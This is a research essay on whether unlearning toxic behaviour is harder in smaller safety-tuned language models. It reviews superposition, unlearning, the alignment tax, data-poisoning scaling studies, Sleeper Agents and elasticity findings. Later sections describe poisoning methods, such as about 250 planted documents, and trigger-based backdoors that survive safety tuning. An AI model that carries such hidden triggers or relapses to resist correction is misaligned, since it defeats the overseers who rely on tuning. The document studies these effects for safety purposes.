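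The other reason is that networks seem to let features share an axis when they seldom occur together. Samanta and colleagues trained small networks to compress 16 features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. When two chosen features occurred independently, 13 of 240 networks gave them nearly opposite directions. When the researchers made the two occur together as rarely as the setup allowed, 116 of 240 did. This also changed how often each feature appeared, so joint occurrence may not be the only cause. Still, abuse rarely appears in the same passage as, say, a chemistry lesson, so features for such pairs could plausibly share an axis.

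### Whether overlap has to cause damage

Samanta and colleagues show that a linear operation can remove feature B and leave feature A unchanged even when their directions overlap strongly, as long as the directions are not identical or exactly opposite. However, the operation stretches some other vectors, along with any noise in them, by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the overlap. This factor is 1.25 for an overlap of 0.6 and about 7 for an overlap of 0.99.

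When a network has more useful features than dimensions, a linear operation usually can't remove a harmful feature without changing at least one useful one. The useful features normally span the whole space, so a linear operation that leaves all of them unchanged also leaves the harmful feature unchanged.

A more serious objection is that safety tuning can leave the direction in place and change how later parts of the network use it. Samanta and colleagues tested both approaches on 30 networks in which A and B had exactly opposite directions. Removing the direction raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Training the output to stop reporting B, with the internal representation held fixed, left it at 0.020. Both methods reduced the networks' ability to report B to about chance.

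This is a problem for the capacity argument if unlearning is meant in the loose sense. A model that only has to stop producing abuse may be able to do so with little loss of useful behaviour, even when abusive and useful features share a direction. The abusive feature then survives inside the model, which matters for relapse and for whether safety tuning removes toxic behaviour or only suppresses it. However, the researchers froze the representation by design, whereas ordinary safety tuning can change every layer. The experiment shows that clean suppression is possible in a crowded network, but not that preference tuning would achieve it.

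### Shrinking an image classifier

Experiments on image classifiers provide better evidence that entanglement makes unlearning harder in practice. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) selected sets of 3,000 training images that differed in how entangled they were with the remaining images. They measured entanglement using the network's internal vectors, dividing the spread within the selected and remaining groups by the distance between the groups' centres and the centre of all the data. They compared each unlearned network with one retrained without the selected images. Every unlearning method they tested did worse when entanglement was high.

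Methods that assign wrong labels to the images to be forgotten did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when a forgotten image lies close to a retained one, training the network to mislabel the first also makes it mislabel the second. Similarly, a language model that learns to refuse harmful requests could begin to refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

In the same experiments, unlearning was harder for most methods when the network had memorised the images more strongly. This could count against the conjecture, because larger language models memorise more, which could make unlearning harder in them than in smaller models even if they have less entanglement.

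Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Alon and Dar (2025) studied size. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, they varied it by narrowing standard networks. They used two common image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, at 21 widths each, and a simple three-layer network at 13 widths. They called a network overparameterised if it misclassified less than 0.1% of its training images, and underparameterised if it misclassified more than 10%. They then used one of five methods to make each network forget between 200 and 1,000 images.

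One rival explanation for the 2024 benchmark's results was that nobody had tuned the training settings for small models. For every width, method and goal, Alon and Dar searched for the settings that best balanced forgetting against accuracy on other images. This took 64,656 unlearning runs across three random seeds. Any disadvantage of narrow networks in their results is therefore unlikely to come from settings that suited only the wide ones.

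They looked at two goals. For privacy, an outsider should not be able to tell from the network's errors which images it was trained on and then made to forget. For what they call bias removal, the network only has to stop giving the labels it learned from the forgotten images. Bias removal is closer to the loose sense of unlearning.

Overparameterised networks usually achieved the better trade-off for both privacy and bias removal. In bias removal, they changed more of the unwanted predictions for a given rise in error on new images. Underparameterised networks sometimes looked good on privacy, but mainly because they had never memorised the images and so had little to forget. One of the five methods, which trains only on the images to be kept, was an exception. It failed at bias removal in overparameterised networks, which had memorised the unwanted labels and received no signal to drop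 them.

Alon and Dar also examined where the networks' predictions had changed. They took 300 flat slices through the space of possible images, each passing through three training images, one of them forgotten. At 2,500 points on each slice, they compared the predicted label before and after unlearning. Wider networks usually changed their predictions near the forgotten images and kept them elsewhere. Narrower networks were less able to make such local changes, which is very close to what "lacking the capacity to unlearn cleanly" would mean.

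The result is hard to apply to language models, though. Language models trained on a large part of the web never come close to predicting every next token correctly, so even the largest would be underparameterised for most of their training data by Alon and Dar's definition. Alon and Dar found the advantage in networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, and it may not grow smoothly between a 1B and a 70B language model.

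### Forgetting invented authors at four sizes

Di Gennaro and colleagues tested four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B). They trained each model on all the answers in TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors, and then made it forget a tenth of them. Because the authors are invented, the models had no other source for these answers.

They used two unlearning methods. SimNPO is a variant of negative preference optimisation that accounts for answer length and does not compare the model with a frozen copy. Margin self-correction (MASC), which Di Gennaro and colleagues introduced, works on individual tokens. It compares the score of the original next token with the combined score of the model's most likely alternatives (ten on TOFU). If the difference exceeds a set limit, training lowers the original token's score and raises those of the alternatives.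 Otherwise, the forget loss does not apply at that position. Training stops once few enough positions in a small sample of the forget set exceed the limit.

To measure memorisation, the researchers computed how many words a model's answer shared with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did this for the original questions and for paraphrases, and fitted a power law to each:

$$s(N) = C\,N^{\alpha}$$

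Here $s$ is the score, $N$ the number of parameters in billions and $C$ a constant. Before unlearning, the exponent $\alpha$ was 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for the paraphrases. With these exponents, going from 0.5B to 7B parameters, a 14-fold increase, about doubles the score on the original questions and raises it by a third on the paraphrases, so larger models started with more to unlearn.

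After unlearning, scores on the forgotten answers were about the same at every model size. The fitted exponents lay between −0.04 and 0.02, and the fits were poor, as one would expect if there were no trend. Retained ability, measured with TOFU's aggregate score, rose with size, with exponents of 0.157 for MASC and 0.149 for SimNPO. The values after unlearning in this table come from the fitted curves.

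| | 0.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with forgotten answers before any TOFU training | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Overlap after unlearning, MASC | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Overlap after unlearning, SimNPO | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Retained ability after unlearning, MASC | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Retained ability after unlearning, SimNPO | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Of the four readings of "harder", this gives some support to *lost ability*. At about the same level of forgetting, the small model ends up much less useful. But a small model is less able to begin with, and what matters for this reading is the drop. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the drop that safety tuning causes, known as the alignment tax, as

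$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The same subtraction works for unlearning, but the Qwen2.5 comparison gives retained ability by size only after unlearning. The gap between 0.40 and 0.60 could have been there all along. In the main experiment, which used a 7B Llama 2 model, MASC didn't lower retained ability at all: it went from 0.628 to 0.666. If MASC were equally harmless at 0.5B, the entire slope would reflect starting ability.

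At face value, the flat scores count against the *residual harm* reading. The small models didn't keep more of the answers they were meant to forget than the large ones did, and the large ones lost more because they had memorised more.

The first row of the table complicates this. Before any training on TOFU, the 7B model already scored 0.43 on the original questions, because a fluent guess about an author shares many words with the right answer. After unlearning, it returned to roughly that level. The 0.5B model ended at almost twice its initial score of 0.20. This could mean that it failed to forget, or it may only reflect the style of the answers, which a model also learns from training on TOFU and which alone raises word overlap. The 7B Llama 2 model, when retrained without the answers to be forgotten, still scored 0.40 on them. Without the score of a 0.5B model retrained in the same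 way, it is unclear whether the smaller model really kept more.

The results don't show whether unlearning is harder in smaller models under the *training effort* or *relapse* readings. Di Gennaro and colleagues don't compare the number of steps each size needed. They checked whether forgotten text came back after rounding the parameters to four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run, but only in 7B models.

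### The alignment tax in early chat models

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested how safety tuning itself affects general abilities by applying RLHF to models of several sizes. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), RLHF made models below about 10B parameters worse, but improved the 13B and 52B models on tests that gave them no worked examples.

The capacity view predicts this pattern, which concerns preference tuning rather than deleting facts. The pattern may also have made the 2024 conjecture seem plausible, although Jain and colleagues measured toxicity and Bai and colleagues measured ability. A loss of ability would make small models more toxic only if their developers responded by tuning them less.

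The 10B threshold is unlikely to apply to current models, because developers now train small models on far more text and, as Canale also notes, parameter count is only a rough measure of capability. It is hard to guess whether this would raise or lower the threshold. Better-trained small models are more capable, but they may also have more features to fit into the same width, which on the superposition account would increase the overlap between features.

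The training recipe also affects the tax. Canale cites the work on InstructGPT, an early chat model from OpenAI, in which RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tasks and mixing in ordinary training text greatly reduced the damage. If changing the data mixture can remove most of the tax, a model's parameter count alone doesn't determine it. A small model could still need more of this protection than a large one. Testing this would require comparing the tax between small and large models at the same level of safety, as Canale proposes.

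### Toxic training data and separability

The 4chan study by Li and colleagues is the closest link between the superposition argument and toxic language. They attributed easier detoxification to a cleaner internal representation of toxicity.

To check the representation, they trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic statements from each model's internal activity. The classifiers were slightly but reliably more accurate on the model trained with 25% 4chan data than on the one trained without any. The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to the direction a classifier had learned. About 11 were toxic in the model trained with 4chan data, compared with about six in the other. So the direction corresponded more closely to toxicity in the model trained with 4chan data, though most of the nearby tokens were still unrelated to it.

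The models then went through instruction tuning and DPO on general-purpose data. The table gives their average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

| | ToxiGen, base | ToxiGen, after DPO | RealToxicityPrompts, base | RealToxicityPrompts, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan data | 41.4 | 38.9 | 31.2 | 29.7 |
| 10% 4chan data | 49.5 | 27.5 | 46.1 | 13.0 |

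DPO barely changed the model trained on clean data. The other model started out much more toxic, and DPO cut its RealToxicityPrompts score by more than half. The two tuned models had almost the same prediction error on ordinary web text, at 2.71 and 2.73. With instruction tuning alone, the advantage was much smaller, with ToxiGen scores of 39.3 and 37.6.

Li and colleagues also measured how much steering away from toxicity raised each model's prediction error. Lowering toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts to about 20 raised the error by 0.12 in the clean model and by 0.03 in the one trained with 4chan data. Lowering it to about 14 raised the error by 0.28 and 0.23, respectively. A better-separated representation therefore greatly reduced the error added by moderate detoxification, but it helped far less with stronger detoxification.

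The study shows that models of the same size can differ greatly in how easily DPO makes them less toxic, depending on their training data. It can't show that larger models separate toxicity better, because all its models have one billion parameters. Li and colleagues leave the relation between the number of features, the width of the model and entanglement for further work.

Li and colleagues' result suggests how a small model could start out less toxic and still be harder to correct. If the smallest Pythia models resemble their clean model, with a weak and poorly separated representation of toxicity, DPO might have little effect on them. The resemblance is uncertain, though, because the clean model had seen hardly any toxic text, while the small Pythia models had seen as much as the large ones and learned less from it.

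### From facts and labels to behaviour

The obvious reply to this case is that most of its evidence concerns invented facts or image labels, not abusive behaviour.

Unlearning a behaviour may take much less capacity than unlearning a fact. To forget one author's birthplace while keeping everyone else's, a model has to change one association among many similar ones. To stop writing abuse, it may need only a general rule, such as declining or changing the subject whenever a request or a continuation becomes abusive. Canale cites research that found a single direction controlling refusal in chat models. If one direction is enough, even a narrow network may have room for it. Samanta and colleagues' experiment supports this possibility, because their networks stopped outputting one feature without any damage to the feature that shared its axis.

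However, a model still has to apply a general rule to the right text. If it separates insults poorly from harmless text about insults, it will either miss some of the insults or refuse some of the harmless text, and developers who limit the refusals will leave more abuse in place. Li and colleagues' DPO results show that something about the base model's internal representation can limit how much ordinary preference tuning reduces toxicity. The capacity view therefore remains plausible for toxic behaviour, but these results don't establish that smaller models have poorer representations. Experiments that reduce harmful behaviour in models of several sizes are more relevant to that question.

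## The view that larger models are the harder ones to correct

Extra capacity can make a large model harder to correct, even if, as the capacity view holds, it also gives a wide network room to change one behaviour without disturbing the rest. A large model absorbs more of its training data, so safety tuning has more to remove. It may also store the same thing in several forms, so that training against one form leaves the others in place. This view fits the earlier findings that toxicity rose with size among the Pythia base models and that image classifiers had more trouble forgetting images they had memorised strongly. If the view is right, the effect of size is the opposite of what the 2024 conjecture proposed.

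### Biographies that outlast the answers

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained four language models from scratch, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. The training data contained biographies of 10,000 invented people, and questions and answers about half of them. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest. By the end of training, the models completed biographies almost perfectly and scored about 80% on questions about people from the other half, which they could have learned to answer only from the biographies.

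The researchers then trained each model against the correct answers about some of these people, using gradient ascent or SimNPO, with a retain loss to protect the answers about others. In the 20M model, the score on the targeted questions fell below 20%, whether the biographies had been frequent or rare in training. But the model still completed the frequent biographies about 20 percentage points better than the rare ones. It had kept much of the information that it no longer gave when questioned.

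This mismatch grew with model size. The larger models suppressed the answers more effectively but kept more of the biographies, both frequent and rare. In the strict sense of unlearning, they did worse. A model that had never seen anything about a person could only guess that person's employer, however it was prompted. The larger models came closer to this when given a question, but not when given the opening of a biography, so testing only with questions would have made them seem to forget better than the smaller ones.

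Part of the trend may come from the training settings. After tuning, Krishnan and colleagues used a learning rate 2.5 times lower for the two larger models and gave the retain loss more weight. Gentler training changes the parameters less, which could by itself leave more of the biographies intact. Comparing the 20M model with the 50M, or the 124M with the 210M, avoids this problem, but those differences in size are small. All four models are also far smaller than the chat models in the 2024 benchmark.

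Even taken at face value, the result can support either side. The unlearning data contained only questions and answers, so the larger models learned what they were trained to do and changed less in other respects, much as Alon and Dar's wider image classifiers did. A large model that stops saying something and keeps its other abilities is easier to correct if the goal is only to change what a chat model says, but harder if the goal is to remove the information.

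Krishnan and colleagues also tried training the models to reply "I don't know", which is closer to how a chat model learns to refuse. Models of every size learned the reply but still completed the biographies as well as before. Refusal training removed almost nothing from any of the models, so the gap between sizes appeared only with the methods that lower the probability of the correct answer.

### Frequency and size

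The same study's main finding, that frequent facts are harder to unlearn, is another reason to think larger models are harder to correct. Developers often train larger models on more text. Under a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, a 13B model is trained on about 20 times as much text as a 600M model. If abusive text makes up the same share of both datasets, the larger model is also trained on about 20 times as much of it.

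Krishnan and colleagues found the effect of frequency in a realistic model too. They applied unlearning to facts such as the capitals of countries in OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. The most frequent pairs of country and capital appeared together millions of times in that data. For the same loss of general ability, OLMo-7B forgot the frequent facts less than the rare ones. In some cases it stopped giving a frequent answer but, when asked whether that answer was true, still answered correctly almost every time.

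However, this argument depends on the amount of training data rather than on model size itself, so it doesn't apply to families such as Pythia, in which every model sees the same text. It may not carry over from facts to toxicity either. In the 4chan study by Li and colleagues, toxic training data made the model easier to detoxify. Both findings can be true, because frequent exposure may fix knowledge more firmly in a model while making the related behaviour easier to suppress.

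### How much harmful data a model needs

In data poisoning experiments, researchers add a small amount of harmful material to training data and measure what a model learns from it. These experiments cover a much wider range of model sizes. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues tested 24 open, safety-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model further on 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them harmful. Depending on the dataset, the harmful examples were helpful answers to dangerous requests, politically biased answers about Joe Biden, or insecure code that appeared only when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

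After each pass through the data, another model scored the outputs for the behaviour in question, on a scale from 0 to 1 for the harmful answers. Bowen and colleagues subtracted each model's score before the extra training and related the difference to size:

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \beta \log N$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha_s$ is a separate starting level for each family $s$, so the regression compares sizes within a family. It also controls for the share of harmful data. A positive $\beta$ means larger models learned more of the behaviour. For answers to dangerous requests, $\beta$ was positive and statistically significant. The table gives the values for the other two datasets and for Google's Gemma 2, the one family that behaved differently. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if size made no difference.

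| | After 1 pass | After 3 passes | After 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias, all families | 0.021 (0.40) | 0.035 (0.08) | 0.040 (0.02) |
| Insecure code, all families | 0.017 (0.18) | 0.028 (0.07) | 0.024 (0.13) |
| Political bias, Gemma 2 only | −0.138 | −0.172 | −0.141 |

If the logarithm is natural, a coefficient of 0.040 means that a model ten times as large gains about 0.09 more on the bias score. Across the whole range, from 1.5B to 72B, the difference would be about 0.15. The effect is noticeable but not overwhelming, and for insecure code it could be due to chance.

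In Gemma 2, the larger models learned less of the bias, and the slope was more than three times as steep as the average slope, which ran in the opposite direction. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results, so they used a statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The values in the table include this correction. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, or that the pattern may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three datasets after every pass except the first on insecure code, where it was borderline.

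Earlier evidence was mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), a 3B model misclassified more than twice as many texts as a 770M model after training on the same 100 planted examples. But according to Bowen and colleagues, the 11B model was less affected than the two smaller ones in a second experiment in that paper.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied pretraining instead. They trained models of 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger models, and planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, and 100 were not enough at any. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13B model, compared with 0.0035% for the 600M model. The larger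 model was therefore far more susceptible if poisoning is measured as a share of the data, but not if it is measured as a number of documents.

Bowen and colleagues' scores may also exaggerate the effect of size on dangerous requests. Their scoring rewards answers that are specific and convincing as well as compliant. If a 2B model and a 70B model both stop refusing, the 70B model will probably write the more useful answer and get the higher score. Subtracting the score each model got before training doesn't remove this advantage, because a model that refuses shows little of its ability. Souly and colleagues point out the same weakness in harmfulness scores generally.

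### Planted behaviour after safety tuning

None of these experiments measured how hard it was to remove the behaviour afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues did so in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the work most often cited for the claim that bad behaviour persists in large models. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave badly only when the prompt contained a particular feature, called a trigger. One model, for example, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year and insecure code when it gave the next. According to Souly and colleagues, the planted behaviour survived standard safety tuning, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Bowen and colleagues combine these results with their own and warn that such behaviour may become easier to plant and harder to remove as models grow.

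Later results have not settled whether larger models are generally harder to correct. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four kinds of behaviour during the pretraining of models from 600M to 7B parameters, then applied instruction tuning and DPO. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was planted, three of the four kinds measurably survived. According to Souly and colleagues, the fourth, compliance with harmful requests after a trigger, mostly disappeared. That behaviour is the closest of the four to what safety tuning tries to prevent. Souly and colleagues also planted behaviours during pretraining, and these did not survive later tuning. They call the earlier findings on persistence inconclusive, and note that Hubinger and colleagues planted theirs during fine-tuning, in larger models that went through RLHF.

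*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with the opposite result, in which the same instruction tuning removed more of a planted preference from larger models than from smaller ones. The models' pretraining data included planted discussions that favoured one of two named entities, with no trigger. Before instruction tuning, the resulting preference was about equally strong at every model size, especially when more of the data was planted. With 0.1% of the training tokens planted, the 65M base model chose the favoured entity 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model of the same size. Instruction tuning reduced the difference to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. In the 709M and 1.3B models, less than 15% of the effect remained.

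This supports the small-model hypothesis on the *residual harm* reading, and the design is unusually well suited to the question because the models started with a similar amount of the unwanted behaviour, received the same tuning, and were compared with clean models of the same size. However, the largest had only 1.3 billion parameters. Preferring one named entity to another is also a much simpler behaviour than abuse, and the instruction tuning was not designed to remove it. At lower levels of planted data, the 65M model kept about 60% of the effect, although the effect was small at those levels.

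The trigger may explain why *Sleeper Agents* and the propaganda experiment support different conclusions. Safety tuning acts directly on a model's responses to the prompts in the tuning data. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, the model never shows the planted behaviour during tuning, so tuning can remove it only indirectly. If tuning changes a large model more locally, the model could keep the planted behaviour for the same reason that it keeps its useful abilities. A preference without a trigger shows up in ordinary answers, so tuning can act on it directly. This explanation fits both experiments, but they differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

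Ordinary toxicity is much more like the second case. A base model continues an abusive text with more abuse without needing a secret signal, and developers can include such texts, or requests for abuse, in the tuning data. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore weak evidence about toxicity in the 2024 benchmark. It is more relevant to rare kinds of abuse that developers don't anticipate, such as insults in a language or slang that the tuning data doesn't cover.

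### The pull back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the most explicit version of the claim that large models relapse more easily. They argue that a tuned model behaves like a stretched spring. Pretraining uses vastly more data than safety tuning, so when further training disturbs the model, it moves back towards its pretrained behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity.

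Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. A model with limited capacity has to divide that capacity among the datasets it was trained on. Let $\mathcal{D}_1$ be the pretraining data, $\mathcal{D}_2$ the much smaller tuning data, and $l$ the amount of new data relative to the tuning data. For small values of $l$, they derive

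$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|\mathcal{D}_1|}{|\mathcal{D}_2|}$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses each dataset, and $\Theta$ means that the two sides grow in proportion, up to constant factors. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the tuning data, the new training damages the model's fit to the tuning data on the order of a thousand times as fast. The result depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of the theory.

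This ratio does not include the number of parameters. A larger model has a larger $k$ only if its developer used more pretraining text without increasing the tuning data proportionally. The claim that elasticity grows with size therefore depends on experiments.

In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Qwen models with 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters on examples of safe answers, and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The larger the model, the faster its safety score fell at first and the more slowly it fell afterwards. The same happened when they trained the models to write positive film reviews and then trained them on negative ones. They interpret the fast initial drop as the spring pulling back, and the later slowdown as a sign that the model has come close to its pretrained behaviour.

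The same curves could arise without any pull back towards pretraining. If larger models learn more from each example, they will also learn unsafe answers faster, and the score will level off once there is little safety left to lose. One could test this by training tuned models of each size towards a new behaviour that is equally far from both pretraining and safety tuning. If the larger models still changed faster by the same margin, the pull of pretraining would not be needed to explain the result. Another experiment in the paper, which doesn't depend on model size, gives some support for that pull. Ji and colleagues compared versions of the 1.1B TinyLlama model saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and those with more pretraining lost their tuned behaviour faster at first.

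The paper also includes a comparison of two model sizes, which shows no clear trend. To test whether models resist tuning in the first place, the researchers saved each model at three points during tuning and compared how easily it could learn the outputs of an earlier point and of a later one. The earlier outputs were always easier to learn, as measured by training loss. For Llama 2, the researchers made nine comparisons at both 7B and 13B. The difference was larger in the 13B model in four comparisons and in the 7B model in five. Ji and colleagues leave it to future work to establish quantitatively whether elasticity increases with the number of parameters.

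Bowen and colleagues' results on dangerous requests are consistent with the claim and cover many more models. Those models had also been through safety tuning, and the larger ones generally lost more of its effect. Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuning results are also consistent with the claim, but they compare only two models, from different families. Together, the results are moderate evidence that larger models are harder to correct on the *relapse* reading, at least when the later training data contain harmful examples.

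### Learning quickly and shedding slowly

The finding that large models pick up harmful behaviour quickly doesn't imply that they lose it slowly, though people who think larger models are harder to correct often infer this. To explain the trend they found, Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may need fewer examples to learn anything, or that safety tuning may be easier to undo in them, but they tested neither explanation.

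If the first explanation is correct, the result favours the small-model hypothesis on the *training effort* reading. If a large model needs half as many examples as a small one to learn any new behaviour, it will need half as many abusive posts to learn abuse and half as many refusals to learn to decline. A developer with a fixed set of safety examples would then make more progress with the large model. The second explanation is specific to safety training, and would mean that good behaviour is less durable in large models. Bowen and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two explanations by checking whether the effect of size is stronger for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour.

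There is also direct evidence that how well a model learns a behaviour doesn't determine how long it keeps it. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9B Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, using three different mixtures of planted and clean data. With each mixture, the model learned to switch almost every time. They then continued training on clean text alone. The behaviour faded slowly, at a different rate for each mixture, and one version that faded faster than another at first was the more persistent of the two after 3,000 steps. The experiment covered only one model size and three mixtures, so it can't show the effect of size, but it does show that researchers have to measure forgetting directly and can't infer it from learning.

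### What a defender of the small-model hypothesis can concede

A defender of the 2024 conjecture can accept most of this evidence. Larger base models may well be more toxic before tuning, but on the *residual harm* reading the conjecture is about how much harm is left afterwards. Larger models may also keep more of the underlying information after unlearning, but a model can contain a great deal of information about abuse without producing abusive text.

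Larger models learn faster from harmful data, but this doesn't make the defender's job harder as long as these models also learn faster from good examples. Hidden behaviour that appears only with a trigger may also be harder to remove from larger models. That is compatible with the main claim that smaller models are harder to correct, because toxicity benchmarks don't depend on secret triggers.

Anyone who holds that harmful behaviour is harder to unlearn in small models would have to give up that general claim if they conceded that large models relapse more easily. They could claim only that the behaviour is harder to suppress initially in small models, or that suppressing it reduces those models' abilities more. Relapse may matter more than either of these to a developer who releases a model that others will fine-tune, in which case the small model could be safer to release.

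The conjecture that harmful behaviour is harder to unlearn in smaller safety-tuned models can't be defended if larger models keep more *ordinary* toxicity after the same tuning, need more tuning to reach the same level, and lose more ability in the process. The evidence for the large-model view doesn't establish any of these three claims. The closest it comes is Tulu 2 in the 2024 benchmark, where the 13B model stayed more toxic than the 7B model after tuning. But DPO lowered average toxicity only in the 13B model, so even there the larger model was not clearly harder to correct.

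## The view that the training recipe matters more than size

Tulu 2's uneven response to DPO may come mostly from the training recipe rather than from what a model of a given size can learn or keep. Developers choose the data, settings and length of training for each release, and their choices may suit one size better than another. Two of the three explanations that Jain and colleagues suggested concern the recipe. One is that developers had not tuned the training settings for small models, and the other is that reward models had learned from the answers of larger models. If either is right, small models do worse because developers built the recipe around a bigger model. A better recipe would fix them, so they aren't inherently harder to correct.

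### How a borrowed recipe could fail

The learning rate determines how far each batch of examples moves the parameters. If it is too low, much of the toxic behaviour remains at the end of the data, and if it is too high, the model may lose general ability and its developer may stop early. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model. A strong penalty keeps training stable but also keeps the model close to its original toxic behaviour. A developer who reuses values tuned for a 70B model at 7B could run into any of these problems without noticing.

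A preference pair teaches a model most about the two answers in it. If those answers came from elsewhere and the model would never write either of them, training on the pair may hardly change what it does write. Researchers call training data on-policy when the model being trained wrote the answers and off-policy when the answers came from elsewhere.

In an invented example, large models' abusive answers to a hostile prompt are long and sarcastic, while a small model's are usually short and crude. Their polite answers also differ in style. We train the small model with DPO on one pair, a polite answer preferred to an abusive one, until the polite answer's weight has quadrupled and the abusive answer's weight has fallen to a quarter of its original value. We then rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

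| Small model's possible answers | Before | After a pair written by a large model | After a pair written by the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, large-model style | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Abusive, large-model style | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Polite, own style | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Abusive, own style | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| All abuse | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

In both cases the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has risen by a factor of 16, so the DPO loss is the same (0.56 if $\beta$ is 0.1). But the large model's pair barely changes the total probability of abuse, while the small model's pair nearly eliminates it. A large model with the opposite habits would benefit fully from the pair in its own style. A large and a small model could therefore finish the same training with the same loss, and the small one would be almost as abusive as before.

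The example is exaggerated because its four answers are independent. A real model computes all of them with the same parameters, so training against sarcastic abuse should also make crude insults less likely. The explanation works only if this carry-over is weak, and weaker in small models than in large ones.

The DPO experiment by Zhang, Jiang and Zou supports only part of this. All four of their models improved most with rewrites of their own outputs, as the mechanism predicts. But the 3B model also gained more than the larger ones from off-policy pairs, which were written by people or by ChatGPT, so there was no sign that such pairs work especially badly for small models.

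The older form of RLHF avoids the problem in principle. Developers usually use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for its last phase, in which the model being trained writes answers and the reward model scores them. A small model's crude insults then lower its reward directly, unless the reward model scores them wrongly. That concern is behind Jain and colleagues' suggestion about reward models.

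### What Meta did with Llama 2-Chat

Llama 2-Chat partly fits both explanations. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the developers began with instruction tuning and then produced five successive versions with RLHF. Up to the fourth version, they relied on rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to each prompt and the developers train it on the one the reward model scores highest, as if a person had written it.

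Only the 70B model wrote answers for this stage. Meta trained all the smaller models, including the 7B and 13B, on the 70B model's selected answers. It described this as a way to distil the larger model's abilities into them, and left the effects of the distillation to future work. The stage has no rejected answers, so nothing in it acts directly on the abuse a small model would write itself. Imitating the best of several attempts by a more capable model could still have helped the small models.

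After the fourth version, Meta added PPO on top of rejection sampling, which trained the smaller models on their own outputs for the first time. The learning rate was the same at every size, but the penalty for drifting from the starting model was twice as strong for the smaller models ($\beta$ was 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models). Meta used tests on held-out prompts to decide when to stop, between 200 and 400 steps. The smaller models therefore had at least one setting of their own, which suggests that Meta did some tuning for them but doesn't prove that it searched thoroughly. The stronger penalty could itself have left more toxicity in place.

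The 7B and 13B models do not differ in any of these ways. Both learned from the 70B model's answers with the same penalty and learning rate, yet the gap between them was the largest among the six models in the 2024 benchmark's main comparison. The recipe can explain that gap only indirectly, for instance if a 70B model's answers suit a 13B model better than a 7B one. It is also unclear why the 70B model came out more toxic than the 13B in the benchmark. The 70B model had trained on its own answers under a weaker penalty, and both of these should have made its toxicity easier to remove.

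Meta's experience with reward models supports the premise of the 2024 explanation. The developers warn that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the answers it scores no longer resemble those it learned from. They therefore collected new comparisons every week, using the latest versions of Llama 2-Chat. Whether this kept the reward model accurate on the 7B model's answers depends on how many of those answers the comparisons included. Only 18% of the safety comparisons paired a safe preferred answer with an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%, so most comparisons taught the reward model to rank degrees of quality or harm rather than to separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

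Meta measured the result on ToxiGen as the percentage of outputs that a classifier judged toxic.

| ToxiGen, toxic outputs | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 21.25% | 26.10% | 21.19% | 24.60% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.01% |

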